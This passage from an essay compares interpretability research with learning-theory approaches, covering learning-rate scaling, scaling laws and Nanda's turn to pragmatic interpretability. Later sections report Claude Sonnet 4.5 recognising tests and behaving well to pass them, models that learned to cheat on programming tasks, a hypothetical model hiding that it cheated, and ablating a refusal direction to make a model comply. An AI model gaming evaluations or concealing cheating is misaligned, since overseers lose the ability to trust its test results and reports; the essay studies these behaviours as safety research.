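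Their most practical example is a forecast about networks that nobody has trained yet. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and a bad choice can ruin a training run. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at every size. Theorists studied what happens as width goes to infinity and wrote the learning rate as

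learning rate = base rate × width^c.

They then worked out the values of c, for different parts of the network, that allow features to keep developing however wide the network becomes. If c is −1, for example, making a network four times as wide means dividing the learning rate by four. With the right scaling, the best base rate hardly changes as the network widens, so a developer can find it using narrow models, which are cheaper to train, and reuse it for a wide one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at the widths people use in practice.

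Making this forecast didn't require interpreting any features, but it covers only whether training will go well, not what the model will do with what it has learned. Simon and colleagues think learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology.

They also want the two fields to work together. Interpretability researchers can give theorists phenomena to explain, such as induction heads and the circular representations in modular addition. Interpretability researchers also take for granted that features are directions, that circuits occupy a limited set of components, that few features matter on any one input, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. Theorists could try to derive these assumptions from the data and the training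 process, or find out when they fail. Researchers have not yet agreed on a mathematical definition of a feature.

An interpretability result can test a theory, as in the case of Othello-GPT. One well-studied simplification of neural networks assumes that their features stay fixed during training, which makes the mathematics much easier. If this described Othello-GPT well, the features that encode the board would exist before training. But probes could read the board accurately only after training, so a theory with fixed features can't explain this result.

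Biderman and colleagues are more critical of current practice. They object that most circuit studies describe what a single finished model computes, when a scientific account should explain why that computation developed. They give the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class of object. These neurons once seemed a promising way to interpret networks, but later work found that they harmed performance and were left over from early training. A researcher who looked only at the finished network could easily have mistaken them for an essential part of it.

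Their alternative is to develop three abilities: predicting a property before training finishes, intervening when training goes wrong, and eventually designing training to produce the properties one wants. In one study they cite, researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal structure for syntax. By changing when this happened, the researchers confirmed that it brings about a later improvement in grammar. That is a much stronger result than finding the structure in a finished model, and it required looking inside. (Barez and colleagues' survey treats research on how models learn as an orientation within interpretability, so the border between the two camps isn't sharp.)

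Studying training doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Biderman and colleagues discuss attempts to predict which passages a large language model will memorise word for word. Researchers tried using smaller models and partly trained copies of the large one. The partly trained copies were better guides than fully trained smaller models, but neither was good enough, and the problem is still open. Researchers had more success with a looser prediction, made in advance, that models would be more likely to memorise text that came late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction.

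### Forecasting without looking inside

Scaling laws have the best record of any method for forecasting models that don't exist yet. A common form is

error = floor + A / N^a,

where N is the number of parameters, and researchers fit the floor, A and a to small models. Suppose that models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters have errors of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 above the floor. Each tenfold increase halves the excess, so a model with 10 billion parameters should have an excess error of about 0.1. Biderman and colleagues report that companies use such forecasts to plan large training runs and to notice early when one is going badly.

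Forecasters can extrapolate the curve successfully without knowing why it has this shape, so a developer who cares only about average error has little reason to wait for a theory. Nobody can yet reliably predict a without first training some models. Simon and colleagues regard predicting it from first principles as a decisive test for any theory of scaling, and the superposition account of error and width is one attempt to do so.

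The average error can hide sudden changes in individual skills. If a model learned 1,000 skills during training, each suddenly and at a different time, and each reduced the average error by 0.001, the error curve would look smooth. If one of those skills were writing working malware, learning it would lower the curve by only 0.001, which nobody would notice. This example is hypothetical, but when Kangaslahti and colleagues separated the error by type of example in a 2026 study, they found sudden improvements in particular skills beneath smooth curves.

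Researchers have extended scaling laws to some benchmarks, but Biderman and colleagues say that predicting capabilities, biases and safety remains unsolved. Even a simple bias is hard to forecast. Suppose a developer wants an image generator's output to match the real share of women in each profession. Training on images with exactly those proportions doesn't achieve this, and neither does any other known training method.

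A forecaster could also extrapolate the length of the tasks that models can complete. Task length is closer than average error to what people want to know, but it doesn't show how a model will use its ability. Two models that can both work on a program for a day would have the same task length, even if one spent part of that day hiding that it had cheated on the tests.

Interpretability could in principle help with these questions, but it has to compete with scaling laws and other methods that don't look inside the model. In the fine-tuning forecasts, a language model that read the training data was useful without access to activations. Even a perfect scaling law for safety might not satisfy Biderman and colleagues, who point out that one can fit a curve to past runs without understanding what drives the trend. I think developers would be right to use such a law anyway, but they would have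 little warning if a new training method made it fail.

### Reasoning models and agents

Training methods have changed a lot since 2024. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train leading models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A program or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Many models also work as agents, using software and reacting to the results over many steps. These changes provide a natural test of whether principles found in earlier networks still hold.

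The principles about representation have a good chance of holding in future networks. Reasoning models based on transformers still have a residual stream, so the argument that linear maps favour linear features still applies. Theories based on the statistics of text are less secure, because reinforcement learning rewards results rather than the prediction of human writing. But reasoning models usually learn from ordinary text first, and there is some evidence that structure from that stage survives. For example, the toxic persona direction was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks.

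Conclusions about a network's algorithms may be less likely to hold for future models than conclusions about how it stores information. Othello-GPT's many local rules, for example, may result from having to compute the board largely in parallel. A reasoning model could write down the board after each move and read it back before considering the next. It might still store the position as the same kind of directions in its activations, but use a very different procedure to compute it.

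Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Nanda's team at the end of 2025, says that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, long chains of thought and agents. One difficulty is that models choose each token partly at random and then continue from whatever they chose. A researcher who could predict every token with 99.9% reliability would predict a 1,000-token answer exactly only 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 tries. She may not need the exact words, since many different texts lead to the same action. But an explanation of how the model produces one token doesn't explain how thousands of tokens together lead to a decision.

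Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, which Nanda's team includes among the simple methods it recommends trying first. This may often be more useful than analysing a circuit, at least when the written reasoning reflects what determines the answer.

### Nanda's change of direction

These difficulties are part of the reason Nanda's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In 2023 he described Othello-GPT as a bet on shared principles. In 2025, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with him by saying that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". Nanda says in the interview, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He no longer sees a realistic way to give the robust guarantees some people want, but he thinks partial understanding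 has already been useful for safety.

Google DeepMind lists several obstacles besides agents and long reasoning. Dictionaries still leave a significant part of the activations unexplained, with no sign that this will change. When a researcher removes a component, other parts of the model can also compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. The team argues that an additional researcher will probably achieve more by working on a practical problem with a measurable result, but it doesn't claim that complete reverse engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

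In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws on a case from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers compared one pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple direction, despite years of work on them.

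The team had also made a prediction of its own, which mostly failed. The researchers expected classifiers that use only a few of a sparse autoencoder's entries to generalise better to unfamiliar inputs than ordinary probes, because such classifiers should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. The failure is unusually helpful evidence because the researchers said what they expected and why, and the result went against a method they had spent much of 2024 developing. They write that they had learned much less from making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, since nobody knew what accuracy would be good enough.

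Nanda still sees a use for general principles, but he seems to expect less of them. Subtracting a direction works only if the model represents something like "this is a test" roughly linearly, so the Sonnet result depends on the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. His team also accepts prediction as a measure of understanding. For instance, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. The team distrusts basic science without clear milestones, which it compares to "fumbling in the dark".

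Timing is a large part of the disagreement. Nanda's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AI could match people across most tasks in two to five years. Simon and colleagues hope to solve their main open problems within a decade, but note that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Both could be right, in which case the principles would arrive too late to guide work on the models that most worry Nanda's team.

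Leo Gao defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks claims that it has failed are exaggerated, citing progress in finding circuits that are simpler and describe the network more faithfully. He also argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them. The commenter thinks they would have done badly if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years.

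Another critic warns in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that if researchers have to beat simple methods on some measure, the work that survives will be whatever improves that measure, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This is a real risk, but I think it depends on the choice of test. Someone who has to forecast how a model will behave on new inputs can't do well just by making the model behave better. Google DeepMind would accept such a forecast as a test, and would judge ambitious reverse engineering by the same kind of result.

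The practical approach also relies on more of Nanda's original argument than it may appear to. His team chose to work on models' awareness of being tested because it wants to suppress that awareness in much more capable models, which nobody can study yet. It regards experiments on Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best ways to predict which methods will work on those future models. This is sensible, but the predictions will hold only if future models represent their awareness of being tested in a similar way.
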